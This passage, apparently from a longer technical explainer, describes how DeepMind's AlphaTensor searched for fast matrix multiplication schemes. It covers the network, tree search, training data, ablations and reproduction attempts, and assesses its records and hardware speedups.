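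AlphaTensor has too many possible moves for its network to give each one a probability, as AlphaZero's does. It uses a variant called Sampled AlphaZero, in which the network draws a small number of moves at random, favouring those it rates as likely, and the search considers only these. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* and proved that as the number of draws grows, the improvement from searching the drawn moves approaches the improvement from searching all moves.

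The theorem guarantees little when few moves are drawn, so the experiments matter more. In Go, which has 362 possible moves, Hubert and colleagues found that drawing 50 per turn gave nearly the same playing strength as considering every move. That is still one move in seven, whereas AlphaTensor draws 32 out of more than 10³³. Their tests on simulated robots are closer to AlphaTensor's situation. In one test, the sampled search controlled a humanoid body with 56 controls, each with a continuous range of values, and beat previously published results with less than a tenth of the practice.

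Sampling makes the search depend heavily on the network. If the network gives an excellent move almost no probability, that move will almost never be among the 32 sampled, and the search cannot discover how good it is.

### The network

The network takes in the current board, the last seven moves (each as a rank-one term) and the number of moves played so far. It needs an input of fixed size, so Fawzi and colleagues pad smaller boards with zeros up to 25×25×25, the board size for 5×5 matrices.

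A board of that size has 15,625 cells. The network first rearranges them into three flat 25×25 grids. In the first grid, rows stand for entries of A and columns for entries of B. The second pairs outputs with entries of A, and the third pairs entries of B with outputs. Each grid covers two of the board's three directions, and each of its cells holds the list of numbers along the third. On the 2×2 board, for example, the cell for a₂ and b₃ in the first grid starts with the list (1, 0, 0, 0), because a₂b₃ appears only in c₁. The network's first layer then turns each cell's list, together with the move number, into 512 numbers that describe the cell.

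To choose a sensible move, the network has to relate distant parts of the board. It does this with *attention*, the central operation in modern language models. Attention recalculates the description of each item in a list as a weighted mixture of information from all the items, with weights that depend on their descriptions. The computation grows with the square of the number of items, so applying attention to a whole grid at once takes a lot of it. *Axial attention* works along one row or column at a time. *Axial Attention in Multidimensional Transformers* (2019) calculates that this reduces the computation by a factor of S for a square image with S rows and S columns. In such an image, two layers, one along rows and one along columns, are enough for information to travel from any cell to any other.

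AlphaTensor's version works on two grids at a time. It takes one entry of A, say a₂, and gathers the 25 cells that pair a₂ with an entry of B and the 25 that pair it with an output. It applies attention to these 50 cells, and does the same for every other entry of A in parallel. It then repeats this for each entry of B, and finally for each output. Each pair of grids requires 25 × 50² = 62,500 comparisons between cells, while full attention over both grids would require about 1.56 million. These three stages form a block, and the network has eight blocks in a row.

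The network is also designed to ignore the order of the rows and columns in its grids, because reordering the slices of a tensor does not change its rank. A network built for photographs would be a poor choice because it would treat neighbouring cells as related, and whether two cells are adjacent does not matter in these grids.

Two smaller networks, called heads, use the result. The *policy head* proposes moves piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. It splits the weights in u, v and w into short pieces and chooses each piece based on the ones before it. This replaces one choice among 10³³ possibilities with a series of choices, each among a manageable number. The probability of a complete move is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so the head can sample from all possible moves without listing them.

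Flipping the signs of two of the three lists leaves the rank-one term unchanged, so every move can be written in four ways. The training data always uses the version in which the first nonzero weights of u and v are both positive, so the network doesn't have to learn all four. If the policy head still samples two versions of the same move, the search merges them.

The *value head* predicts the score from the current board on, in effect estimating how many more moves the player will need. It gives eight numbers instead of one, marking levels in the range of likely scores, from a poor score that 15 games in 16 would beat to an excellent one that only one game in 16 would beat. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) describes this way of representing a distribution and shows that the plain average of the levels gives the usual single estimate.

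Training makes some of the eight numbers more optimistic than others by penalising their errors unevenly. The penalty for the highest number is fifteen times as large when it is too low as when it is too high by the same margin, and the reverse is true for the lowest. The highest number therefore settles near a score that games rarely exceed. When Fawzi and colleagues repeated one of their 4×4 experiments with a value head that instead gives a probability to each of a set of categories, the best scheme had 52 products rather than 49.

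### The tree search

Like AlphaZero, AlphaTensor runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each turn, storing the positions it reaches in a tree. The search broadly follows the method in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced AlphaZero's successor, MuZero. Unlike MuZero, which has to learn the rules of its games, AlphaTensor can calculate the result of each move by subtraction.

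Each *simulation*, or imagined continuation of the game, begins at the current board and moves down the tree. At every position it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried a so far, and n(a) is the number of those simulations. N is the sum of n(a) over all moves from that position, and p(a) is the share of the 32 draws that produced a. The second part of the formula is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network produced often and the search has rarely tried. If N is 100, a move that came up once in the 32 draws and has no visits yet gets a bonus of about 0.39. A move that came up four times and already has 19 visits gets about 0.08, so it needs a good average result to keep being chosen.

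The factor c sets the weight of this bonus. It starts at 1.25 and grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, reaching only 1.29 after 800 visits. MuZero uses the same constants. AlphaZero uses the network's probability for p(a), but AlphaTensor uses the share of draws, following Hubert and colleagues' correction for sampling. The network already draws likely moves more often, so weighting them by probability as well would count their advantage twice.

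When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network samples 32 moves for future simulations to try and estimates the score from that position. The search then passes the result back up the path. If the new position is three moves below the current board and the network estimates that 44 more moves are needed, the result for the first of those three moves is −47, which the search includes in that move's average.

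AlphaZero would use the expected score as its estimate. AlphaTensor averages only the value head's most optimistic predictions, those for levels above 75%. For example, the value head might predict a score of −50 at all eight levels from one position, and −54 at six levels and −47 at the top two from another. A plain average ranks the first position higher, at −50 against −52.25. AlphaTensor ranks the second higher, because the top two predictions average −47 for the second position and −50 for the first.

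Such optimism suits TensorGame, which has no opponent and no randomness, so a sequence of moves that works once will always work. In chess it would be reckless, because an opponent could exploit it. Fawzi and colleagues wanted the shortest game they could find, and it didn't matter how many long ones came before it.

The order of the subtractions doesn't affect the result, so different sequences of moves often lead to the same board. Strassen's seven products can be played in 5,040 orders, but these pass through only 128 different boards. The search keeps a table of the boards it has reached and merges identical ones, which saves it from spending much of its effort on boards it has already studied.

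AlphaTensor runs 200 simulations per turn early in training and 800 after the first 50,000 training steps. The number of visits to each move then serves as an improved policy. AlphaTensor discards every move with a lower value than the most visited one and picks at random among the rest, favoring those with more visits. It reuses the part of the tree below the chosen move in the next turn. Because of this reuse and the merging, some positions collect ten times as many visits as others, so the system evens out very large counts before using them.

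In 800 simulations with 32 new moves each, AlphaTensor can consider at most 25,600 moves per turn, out of the 10³³ available for 4×4 matrices.

### One round of training

AlphaTensor runs two kinds of process at the same time. *Actors* play games, and a *learner* trains the network on them. One round goes like this:

1. An actor takes the latest version of the network and picks a format at random, from the smallest up to 5×5×5. It usually plays in new coordinates too, having applied a random change of basis to the tensor.
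2. It plays a game, with a full tree search before each move, until the board is clear or it has made 125 moves.
3. It sends the game to the learner: every board, the search's visit counts for each one, and the final score. The learner keeps the latest 100,000 games, and stores the 1,000 best separately.
4. The learner assembles a batch of 2,048 positions. About 70% come from recent games and 5% from the best ones. The other 25% are synthetic demonstrations, made by adding up random rank-one terms so that the answer is known in advance.
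5. It adjusts the network as in AlphaZero, using the search's visit counts and the scores that the games achieved. For a demonstration, the policy head learns from the next move of the known answer instead.
6. The actors receive the new network for their next games.

The network learns little from its own games early in training, so for the first 10,000 steps, demonstrations make up 90% of each batch and the actors' games 10%.

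Fawzi and colleagues trained the network on 64 cores of TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while 1,600 actors played games on separate TPUs. A run took about a week, with 600,000 training steps and some 1.2 billion positions. AlphaZero's training was on a similar scale. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs of an earlier generation to play games and 64 to train the network, for 700,000 steps with batches twice as large.

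It is hard to say how much computation each discovery took. The one-week figure is for a single run, and the published records come from several. Deza and colleagues complain that the paper does not report how long the trained system takes to find a scheme. They describe the system as training for a week on 64 TPUs, but that leaves out the 1,600 actors, which probably did most of the computation, since every move of every game required hundreds of network evaluations.

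The experiment was also hard for outsiders to repeat. DeepMind released the schemes, which anyone can check, and gave the network in pseudocode, but it did not publish the training program. In *OpenTensor*, Sun and Li (2024) rebuilt the system from DeepMind's paper and found the work very difficult because it involved so many separate tricks. They report that their version is sensitive to its settings and that DeepMind's original values are close to the best.

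Each of Sun and Li's experiments ran for about 40 hours on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. To save computation, they trained mainly on synthetic demonstrations and skipped most of the self-play, so they did not test the full method. They conclude that their system can find efficient algorithms, but the only 2×2 scheme they print uses eight multiplications, as many as the ordinary method.

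## What made the problem tractable

Some features of the search for small schemes would help any program. For example, a finished scheme is easy to check, and a tensor has the same rank in any coordinate system. AlphaTensor has components that exploit these features, and DeepMind (2022) called three of them crucial: a network designed for tensors, synthetic training data and the use of symmetries.

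To find out how much each component mattered, Fawzi and colleagues ran *ablations*, repeating an experiment with a different component switched off each time. The experiment was the search for 4×4 schemes in ordinary arithmetic, where the standard method needs 64 products.

| Component removed | Products in the best scheme | Saving on the ordinary 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic demonstrations | 64 | 0 |
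| Self-play | 60 | 4 |
| Change of basis | 58 | 6 |
| Signed permutations | 53 | 11 |
| Replay of the best games | 52 | 12 |
| Value head with eight levels | 52 | 12 |
| None (full system) | 49 | 15 |

### Cheap moves and a graded score

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that many mathematical problems are easy to evaluate but hard to solve. Matrix multiplication is an extreme case, because AlphaTensor can do exact arithmetic for every move it considers as well as for the finished scheme.

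AlphaTensor's training is practical only because the result of a move can be worked out quickly. A run trains on about 850 million positions from self-play and uses each at most once. A game has at most 125 moves, so the actors must play at least 6.8 million games. With up to 800 simulations before each move, they simulate roughly 600 billion moves. If working out each result took one second, 1,600 actors would need about twelve years. In TensorGame, it takes only a subtraction on a board of at most 15,625 small whole numbers. By contrast, the system built by Romera-Paredes and colleagues scores computer programs, which can take minutes each for many problems of interest, but their results needed only about a million programs.

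The short list of allowed weights also keeps the network's task manageable. A move for 5×5 matrices has 75 weights, each with five possible values. KDnuggets' *First Open Source Implementation of DeepMind's AlphaTensor* (2023) calculates that a table with a probability for every such move would fill about 10⁴⁴ gigabytes. If the network instead chooses five weights at a time, it has 3,125 options at each of 15 steps, and the probabilities fit into 187.5 kilobytes. The options could not be listed this way if the weights could be any decimal number.

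TensorGame also gives partial credit. The penalty for an unfinished game depends on the tensor that remains, and a finished game scores better if it uses fewer products. A network that improves from 58 products to 57 for 4×4 matrices gets a better score, although both results are far from a record. A SAT search for a scheme with 48 products gives no partial credit, because an assignment either satisfies the whole formula or does not.

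### Three sources of training data

Finding the rank-one terms of a given tensor is NP-hard in general, but anyone can choose some terms and add them up. The result is a tensor with a known decomposition. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million *synthetic demonstrations* in this way:

1. Choose the number of terms, R, at random from 1 to 125.
2. Fill the lists u, v and w of each term with random weights. In ordinary arithmetic, a weight is 0 with a probability of 80%, 1 or −1 with 9.9% each, and 2 or −2 with 0.1% each. Modulo 2, 0 and 1 are equally likely.
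3. If one of the three lists contains only zeros, draw that term again.
4. Add up the R terms, and store the sum together with the terms.

The sum of the terms is the opening board of a game, and the terms are a winning sequence of moves. After each move, the remaining terms still solve the remaining board. A demonstration has 63 terms on average, so 5 million demonstrations provide about 315 million positions, each with a good next move and an upper bound on the moves needed to finish.

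These boards look nothing like the ones AlphaTensor has to solve. On the largest board, one random term fills 125 cells on average, as many as the whole 5×5 matrix multiplication tensor, and a typical demonstration adds together dozens of such terms. Still, some of what the network learns from them helps with the real problem. For the ablation without self-play, Fawzi and colleagues trained the network only on demonstrations, then used it with the tree search on the 4×4 tensor. The search found a scheme with 60 products, four fewer than the ordinary method.

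With self-play but no demonstrations, the system reached only 64 multiplications, the same as the ordinary method. Fawzi and colleagues don't explain this result, but the cause may be the penalty for unfinished games, which is all an untrained network has to learn from. In the 2×2 game, Strassen's first product raises the bound behind this penalty from 8 to 10, whereas clearing a single cell lowers it to 7. The penalty therefore favours the ordinary method at first. Demonstrations give the network complete games from the start, including many in which the terms overlap and partly cancel.

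The demonstrations are flawed because the stored solution may not be the shortest. For example, if two terms share u and v, adding their w's merges them into one. When Sun and Li rebuilt AlphaTensor as OpenTensor, they noticed that this flaw made a network trained on demonstrations always overestimate the rank. They filtered the data with a test for repeated products of two vectors, which flagged over 70% of their demonstrations as redundant.

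That share probably depends heavily on the size of the matrices. With the probabilities above, two random terms for 2×2 matrices have two vectors in common (up to sign) about 4% of the time. For 4×4 matrices, whose vectors are four times as long, the figure is about three in a million. Even a demonstration with 125 terms would contain such a pair about 2.5% of the time. So this defect was probably minor in the demonstrations for AlphaTensor's larger formats, although terms can also be redundant in subtler ways.

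Self-play provides positions that arise when decomposing a matrix multiplication tensor, and random tensors do not. But self-play also depends on the demonstrations, since a network that plays badly produces bad games to learn from. Fawzi and colleagues report that training on both kinds of data did substantially better than training on either alone. In the ablations, training on both gave 49 products, compared with 60 and 64 for training on only one.

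The third source is a separate store of the 1,000 best games. It keeps them in use after newer games have pushed them out of the main store, and each has about seven times the weight of an ordinary game in a batch. Without this replay of the best games, the best scheme had 52 products.

### One tensor in 100,000 coordinate systems

A change of basis can make a board look quite different without changing its rank. For example, replacing every coordinate 2 in the 2×2 tensor with the sum of coordinates 1 and 2 turns the 1 in cell (2,3,1) into two ones, at (1,3,1) and (2,3,1), and the 1 in (2,4,2) into four ones. The new board has 15 nonzero cells instead of eight, and one of them holds a 2.

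Seven moves are still enough to clear the new board. Subtracting the second weight from the first in every u, v and w turns a solution of the new board into a solution of the original. The conversion is exact and keeps the number of terms the same. The system therefore needs to succeed in only one basis. A 49-product solution in new coordinates gives a 49-product scheme in the original coordinates, even if the system has failed in every other basis it tried.

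Fawzi and colleagues generated 100,000 changes of basis in advance, and the actors play about 99.8% of their games in one of them. Each change of basis applies a single matrix to all three directions of the board, because using the same matrix for all three worked better in early experiments. Each matrix is the product of an upper and a lower triangular matrix, both with 1 or −1 in each diagonal position and mostly zeros elsewhere. For the largest board, the two triangular matrices together have an average of only nine nonzero entries off the diagonal. Their product always has determinant 1 or −1, so its inverse also consists of whole numbers, and a scheme with whole-number weights still has them after AlphaTensor converts it back.

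Playing in many bases makes the games more varied and gives the system many attempts at the same problem. It also partly gets around the restriction to weights from −2 to 2. In the example above, a list that starts with 2 and −2 becomes one that starts with 4 and −2. Some of the 4×4 schemes that AlphaTensor found contain −3 and −4, which the network cannot output directly.

The search still cannot find schemes that need halves, because these changes of basis always turn whole numbers into whole numbers. Modulo 2, where the only weights are 0 and 1, a new basis makes no additional schemes available, so it can help only through variety and repeated attempts. Removing the changes of basis from the experiment in ordinary arithmetic raised the best multiplication count from 49 to 58.

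AlphaTensor uses a simpler kind of change much more often. A *signed permutation* reorders the coordinates and flips some of their signs. Whenever the tree search reaches a new position, the system applies one of 100 fixed signed permutations, chosen at random, to the board, uses the network to generate moves, and converts those moves back to the original coordinates. It also applies signed permutations to the positions it trains on. The network's attention layers ignore the order of rows and columns, but its first layer and its policy head do not, and neither ignores signs. The network can therefore propose different moves for two versions of the same board, and choosing a version at random makes the search depend less on how the network handles any one of them. Without signed permutations, the best scheme had 53 products.

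Finally, the order of moves doesn't matter, so Fawzi and colleagues create an extra training example from each finished game by swapping a random move with the last one. They report no ablation of this step.

### Learning from neighbouring formats

Larger matrix multiplication problems contain smaller ones. If the last row of a 4×4 matrix A is zero, multiplying A by another 4×4 matrix amounts to multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×4 one, a problem of format 3×4×4. This is some reason to expect that a network could apply what it learns from one format to another, although nothing in AlphaTensor's design specifies how the formats are related.

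Training on other formats as well let AlphaTensor beat Strassen's count of 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. It found a scheme with 47 when trained on all formats up to 5×5×5, but nothing better than 49 when trained only on 4×4 matrices.

Fawzi and colleagues examined one of the runs that had reached 47 products and found that it involved three formats: 3×3×4, 3×4×4 and 4×4×4. They then trained a new network from scratch, adding the solutions for 3×3×4 and 3×4×4 to its demonstrations, and it very quickly rediscovered 47-product schemes for 4×4. Adding the solutions for only one of the two smaller formats did not produce this result.

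The follow-up is better evidence than the original comparison. Training on many formats changes several things at once, including the variety of positions the network sees, but in the follow-up Fawzi and colleagues supplied particular solutions and tested each set separately. They don't say how often they repeated the test or how long "very quickly" was, and they don't identify what the network used from the smaller schemes. They describe the effect for only one target, so it is unclear how general it is.

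The researchers also trained one system in both kinds of arithmetic. In ordinary arithmetic, it found a different mix of schemes from a system trained on ordinary arithmetic alone. This added variety, but the multiplication counts were the same.

### What the ablations cannot show

In the ablation table, removing demonstrations adds 15 products and removing the replay of best games adds three. These figures can't be read as separate contributions, because the six increases total 45 products and the full system saves only 15 compared with the ordinary method. The components evidently depend on each other. For example, demonstrations make self-play useful, and good games have to occur before there is anything to replay.

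Each row removes one component from the full system, so the table doesn't show how the components would perform alone or in pairs, or whether a simpler system could reach 49. No row removes the network or the tree search, so the ablations don't show whether the problem needed learning at all. A version without one component might also have done better with its other settings adjusted, but Fawzi and colleagues report no such adjustment.

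The table gives one number per row, with no repeated runs or margins of error. Each number comes from the best scheme found, and a search that uses random sampling could find a better or worse one on another attempt. The difference between 52 and 53 therefore means very little, though chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 49 and 64.

All the ablations use a single format in ordinary arithmetic, for which the record had been 49 products since 1969. They test whether a reduced system can match that old record. Only the comparison between training on one format and training on many involves a new record, and it is not in the table.

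Ablations can't remove the properties of the problem itself, so none of them shows what would happen if checks were slow or inexact, or if there were no way to build solved examples. The argument that these properties matter is based on how the system works and on the estimates above.

### Attempts to rebuild the system

Independent reproductions could have settled some of these questions, but the two early attempts did not get far enough. OpenTensor includes most of the techniques described here. Sun and Li compared three ways of training it: the original method, that method with the order of moves shuffled, and both with redundant demonstrations filtered out. Each addition made the network learn faster and reach a lower training error.

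That is useful evidence about imitation, but a network can get better at reproducing known decompositions of random tensors without finding better matrix multiplication schemes. OpenTensor, which omitted most of the self-play, reported only an eight-product 2×2 scheme. This is consistent with the poor result of AlphaTensor's ablation without self-play, but it is weak support because Sun and Li also used far less computation.

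Before Sun and Li, the programmer of OpenAlphaTensor, a reconstruction described on KDnuggets, also struggled with DeepMind's description. He found that the paper relied on several previous papers instead of explaining in depth how the actors play, so he had to fill in the missing steps himself. He also estimated that one game's search could need 480 gigabytes of memory in the worst case, while his workstation had 128. When he described the project in March 2023, the network was still training and he had no results to report.

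Neither project tested the full method, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the ablations. The evidence for why AlphaTensor found its schemes still comes almost entirely from DeepMind.

### Conditions for using the same recipe

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis says he looks for three things in a scientific problem: a huge number of combinations to search, enough data or a simulator that can generate more, and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. He says many problems fit this description.

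AlphaTensor's recipe asks for more. Hassabis's criteria also cover AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from about 150,000 known structures and gives approximate answers. AlphaTensor had no comparable collection of solved examples, and an approximate scheme would have been worthless to it. A problem suits its recipe if it meets these conditions:

- **Exact and cheap rules.** A computer can work out the result of each move almost instantly and can tell with certainty when a solution is complete.
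- **A finite choice of moves.** The number of moves can be enormous, as long as the network can build each one from small pieces.
- **A graded score.** Poor solutions and unfinished attempts still show the system which direction is better.
- **Easy construction from the answer.** A program can produce millions of solved examples by starting with the solutions.
- **Many equivalent forms.** The same problem can take many different forms, and a solution to any one of them converts exactly into a solution to the original.
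- **Related problems of different sizes.** Solutions to smaller cases help with larger ones. AlphaTensor could match the old 4×4 record modulo 2 without this help, but it needed it to reach 47.

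## What AlphaTensor found and what it did not

Fawzi and colleagues ran AlphaTensor on all 20 formats with dimensions from 2 to 5, ignoring the order of the dimensions. It matched the best multiplication count then known in 15 of them and beat it in the other five, though only modulo 2 for 4×4 and 5×5 matrices.

| Format | Previous best | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic |
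|---|---|---|---|
| 3×4×5 | 48 | 47 | 47 |
| 4×4×4 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 4×4×5 | 64 | 63 | 63 |
| 4×5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5×5 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

AlphaTensor tied earlier results for 2×2 and 3×3 matrices, among others. For 2×2, the trained system rediscovered Strassen's scheme within minutes, according to Quanta Magazine. For 3×3, it matched Laderman's 23 products. Tomar later proved that 22 products are not enough modulo 2 or with whole-number weights, the only cases AlphaTensor searched, so it could not have done better.

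The three records in ordinary arithmetic come with the fewest conditions. Their weights are whole numbers, so the schemes work in any arithmetic.

In four of the five formats, the old record came from combining schemes for smaller formats. The 80-product scheme for 4×5×5 used a 40-product scheme for 2×5×5 twice, and the 64-product scheme for 4×4×5 combined schemes with 26 and 38 products. Fawzi and colleagues knew of no earlier search program that could handle even 4×4×4. Part of AlphaTensor's success therefore came from searching directly in formats where others had only been able to combine smaller schemes.

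### Two records that hold only modulo 2

The 4×4 result received the most attention. DeepMind presented it as the first improvement on two levels of Strassen's scheme "in a finite field" in 50 years. That field is arithmetic modulo 2, so if the matrices contain ordinary whole numbers, the 47 products determine only whether each entry of the answer is even or odd. Mackenzie (2023), in *After Artificial Intelligence Breaks Longstanding Matrix Multiplication Records, Humans Quickly Do Better*, calls this "at best, a niche application".

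Fawzi and colleagues tried to lift their 47-product schemes for 4×4 matrices and their 96-product schemes for 5×5 by choosing signs, as Heule, Kauers and Seidl had done for 3×3. They searched for the signs with a SAT solver, which proved that no choice works for any of the schemes.

The proof rules out only lifts in which every 1 becomes +1 or −1 and every 0 stays 0. A lift with larger weights may still exist, because modulo 2 a weight of 3 also equals 1 and a weight of 2 equals 0. An unrelated 47-product scheme for ordinary numbers may also exist, as Fawzi and colleagues point out. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's best results stayed at 49 and 98 products.

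### Why a record need not improve the growth rate

The formula ω ≤ 3 · log R / log(nmp) gives the exponent for each new scheme. The 47-product scheme for 4×4 matrices has an exponent of log 47 / log 4 = 2.7773, which Fawzi and colleagues round up to 2.778. The 76-product scheme for format 4×5×5 has an exponent of 3 · log 76 / log 100, or about 2.821, which is worse than Strassen's 2.807.

| Format | New count | Exponent before | Exponent after | Most products that would beat Strassen |
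|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4×4 (modulo 2) | 47 | 2.807 | 2.777 | 48 |
| 3×4×5 | 47 | 2.836 | 2.821 | 46 |
| 4×5×5 | 76 | 2.855 | 2.821 | 74 |
| 4×4×5 | 63 | 2.847 | 2.836 | 60 |
| 5×5×5 (modulo 2) | 96 | 2.849 | 2.836 | 91 |

Only the first of these improves on Strassen for large matrices. A scheme sets a record by beating the previous best for its own format, which may have been poor. The growth rate depends on how much the scheme saves relative to its size, because the saving compounds at every level of the recursion, and a larger format allows fewer levels.

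Strassen's scheme saves one product in eight each time the matrices double in size. The ordinary method takes 100 products for the 4×5×5 format, as many as for square matrices of size about 4.64, which is about 2.2 doublings from size 1. At Strassen's rate, that many doublings would reduce the 100 products to 74.4. AlphaTensor's 76 clearly improves on the previous best of 80, but Strassen's 1969 scheme is still better for very large matrices. The 3×4×5 record also falls short of Strassen's rate, by a single product.

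Modulo 2, the saving from using 47 multiplications instead of 49 grows with matrix size. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes six levels of a 4×4 scheme, so the total falls from 49⁶ multiplications to 47⁶, which is 22% fewer.

Even so, 2.777 is far from the best exponent known at the time, which Quanta Magazine gives as 2.3728596. The methods behind that figure beat Strassen's only for extremely large matrices. J. M. Landsberg, a mathematician at Texas A&M University, told Mackenzie that AlphaTensor "has not advanced our scientific knowledge", though it had drawn interest to the problem. That is right about the exponent but seems harsh on the work as a whole, since nobody had before beaten 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices in any arithmetic that allows recursion. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, who shared the exponent record, was milder, telling Quanta Magazine, "I felt like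 it was a little overhyped."

### More than 70 larger formats

Fawzi and colleagues also improved the record for more than 70 formats with dimensions up to 12. They did this by combining small schemes that AlphaTensor had found, a step that needs no learning. AlphaTensor did not play TensorGame at these larger sizes.

One of their examples is format 5×8×10, where Fawzi and colleagues lowered the record from 291 products to 287 by combining a known 33-product scheme for 2×4×5 with AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme for 3×4×5. The total works out if Strassen's scheme serves as the top level:

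1. Split A's five rows into three and two, and its eight columns into four and four. Split B's ten columns into five and five. Both matrices are now 2×2 arrangements of blocks.
2. Strassen's products m₁, m₃, m₅ and m₇ each need a 3×4 block times a 4×5 block.
3. The products m₂ and m₄ use only the lower blocks of A, which have two rows. The product m₆ also involves an upper block, but it contributes only to c₂₂, which has two rows, so its third row is unnecessary.
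4. That gives four products of format 3×4×5 and three of format 2×4×5, or 4 × 47 + 3 × 33 = 287.

With the old count of 48 multiplications for 3×4×5, the same sum comes to 291, the previous record, so saving one multiplication in the small scheme saved four in the larger one.

Their 498-product scheme for 9×9 matrices is more surprising, because the product counts it combines were all already known. The top level is a 15-product scheme for 2×3×3. Six of its products become 3×3 multiplications, with 23 products each, and the other nine become 6×3×3 multiplications, with 40 each. AlphaTensor contributed a 15-product scheme whose zeros are placed so that six of the block products can be small. Fawzi and colleagues tried every scheme AlphaTensor had found as the top level, with every distinct way of fitting the original matrix into its blocks. A large collection of different schemes can therefore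 be useful even if none of them sets a record.

### Thousands of different 4×4 schemes

For 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 50,000 schemes with 49 products. Before that, the only known way to reach 49 was to nest Strassen's scheme in itself.

A large number of schemes means little if they are *equivalent*, meaning that one can be turned into another by changing the bases of the matrices, exchanging the roles of A, B and the output (with transposition where needed), and reordering the products. All seven-product schemes for 2×2 matrices are equivalent to Strassen's. For 4×4 matrices, Fawzi and colleagues proved that their collection contains at least 14,235 schemes that are equivalent neither to each other nor to Strassen's scheme nested in itself.

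Trying every possible change of basis is infeasible, so they looked for properties that equivalent schemes must share, since two schemes that differ in such a property cannot be equivalent. The simplest is the ordinary matrix rank of each u, v and w when its 16 weights are written as a 4×4 matrix. In the nested Strassen scheme, one product has three matrices of rank 4, twelve products have three of rank 2, and the remaining 36 have three of rank 1. AlphaTensor's schemes showed 38 such patterns, 37 of them new.

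To separate schemes with the same pattern, they used a finer test. Many schemes contain exactly one product whose three weight matrices multiply to the identity matrix. A change of basis can turn all three matrices into the identity, which leaves much less freedom in how to write the other 48 products. They then distinguished 14,207 schemes by comparing the products' characteristic polynomials, a standard algebraic fingerprint. Another 28 schemes, to which the test does not apply, bring the total to 14,235.

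The schemes also differ in their number of nonzero weights, which ranges from 455 to 636. This matters in practice because it largely determines how many additions a scheme needs.

### Schemes tuned to a chip

Fawzi and colleagues then used AlphaTensor to search for algorithms that ran fast, not just ones that used few multiplications. The task was to multiply two 8,192×8,192 matrices on each of two chips, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor (GPU) and Google's TPU v2. They split each matrix into 16 blocks of size 2,048×2,048, used a 4×4 scheme to combine the blocks, and multiplied the results with the chip's standard routine.

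Whenever an actor finished a game with a correct scheme, it sent the scheme to a server with the target chip. The server compiled the scheme, timed it and returned an extra reward based on how its running time compared with that of two levels of Strassen. The system had no information about the chips except these timings. AlphaTensor received this reward only late in training, after it had learned to find schemes with few products.

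Differences of a few per cent were hard to measure. With a simple timing method, estimates of one scheme's speed advantage over Strassen's ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mostly because the GPU kept changing its clock speed. Fawzi and colleagues therefore timed Strassen's scheme immediately before or after each candidate and used the ratio of the two times. They timed the most promising candidates on up to 17 servers. For the published GPU results, they fixed the clock speed and took the median of 200 runs.

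These are the gains over standard multiplication on the same chip:

| Matrix size | V100, Strassen twice | V100, AlphaTensor | TPU v2, Strassen twice | TPU v2, AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| 12,288 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 11.2% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 13.9% |

The tuned schemes have 49 products, the same as Strassen's scheme applied twice. If additions and memory traffic took no time, replacing 64 block products with 49 would make the multiplication about 31% faster, so most of that theoretical gain is lost at size 8,192. The tuned schemes use more additions than Strassen's, but they run faster because the compiler can merge their additions with neighbouring operations more efficiently.

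That advantage is specific to one chip and its compiler. When Fawzi and colleagues ran each scheme on the other chip, the gains at size 8,192 fell from 8.5% and 10.3% to 2.8% and 4.4%. On the TPU, the scheme tuned for the GPU was slower than plain Strassen. Tuning for matrix size also helped. At size 16,384 on the TPU, a scheme optimised for that size gained 13.5%, compared with 11.2% for the one optimised for 8,192.

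The timings exclude moving data to and from the chip's memory, cutting the matrices into blocks, and reassembling the answer. Fawzi and colleagues argue that a chip usually performs many multiplications in a row, which spreads the time spent moving data across all of them, and that careful low-level code would make the cutting and reassembly take almost no time. Both arguments are reasonable, but the published code did not include such low-level work.

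### Whether the gains matter in practice

DeepMind claimed an improvement of 10–20% over standard methods. Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University and of AI at RWTH Aachen University, objected in Hahn's article *AlphaTensor* that the gain over known fast methods was only about 4% at size 8,192 and about 2% on the GPU at 20,480. Other systems for automatic algorithm design had often sped up their targets by factors of 2 to 50, and the paper reported no results from real applications. In the same article, Markus Bläser said he found the hardware tuning more interesting than the new records, because a human would find it very hard to exploit a chip's quirks in this way.

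Hoos chose the fairer baseline, since Strassen's scheme was freely available. But a factor of 50 was never possible here. Zhu, Cao and colleagues point out in *FalconGEMM* (2026) that the chip makers' libraries already run standard multiplication close to the hardware's limit.

DeepMind's Strassen baseline may have been weak. Brown (2022), writing to the developers of the matrix library BLIS, recalled that hand-written Strassen code had gained more than 10% on ordinary processors, whereas DeepMind's version gained 7–9% on the TPU. Brown could not tell whether the chip or the code was responsible for the difference. Fawzi and colleagues treat low-level programming as a separate job and expect that experts could speed up AlphaTensor's schemes as well.

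Fast schemes lose accuracy because they create large terms that later cancel. Strassen's scheme computes c₁₂ as a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Suppose a₁₁ and b₂₂ are a billion, and a₁₂ and b₁₂ are a billionth. The correct answer is 2. A computer that keeps 16 digits rounds the first bracket to minus a billion and the second to a billion, so the two products cancel to give 0. The ordinary method computes a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂ and gets 2.

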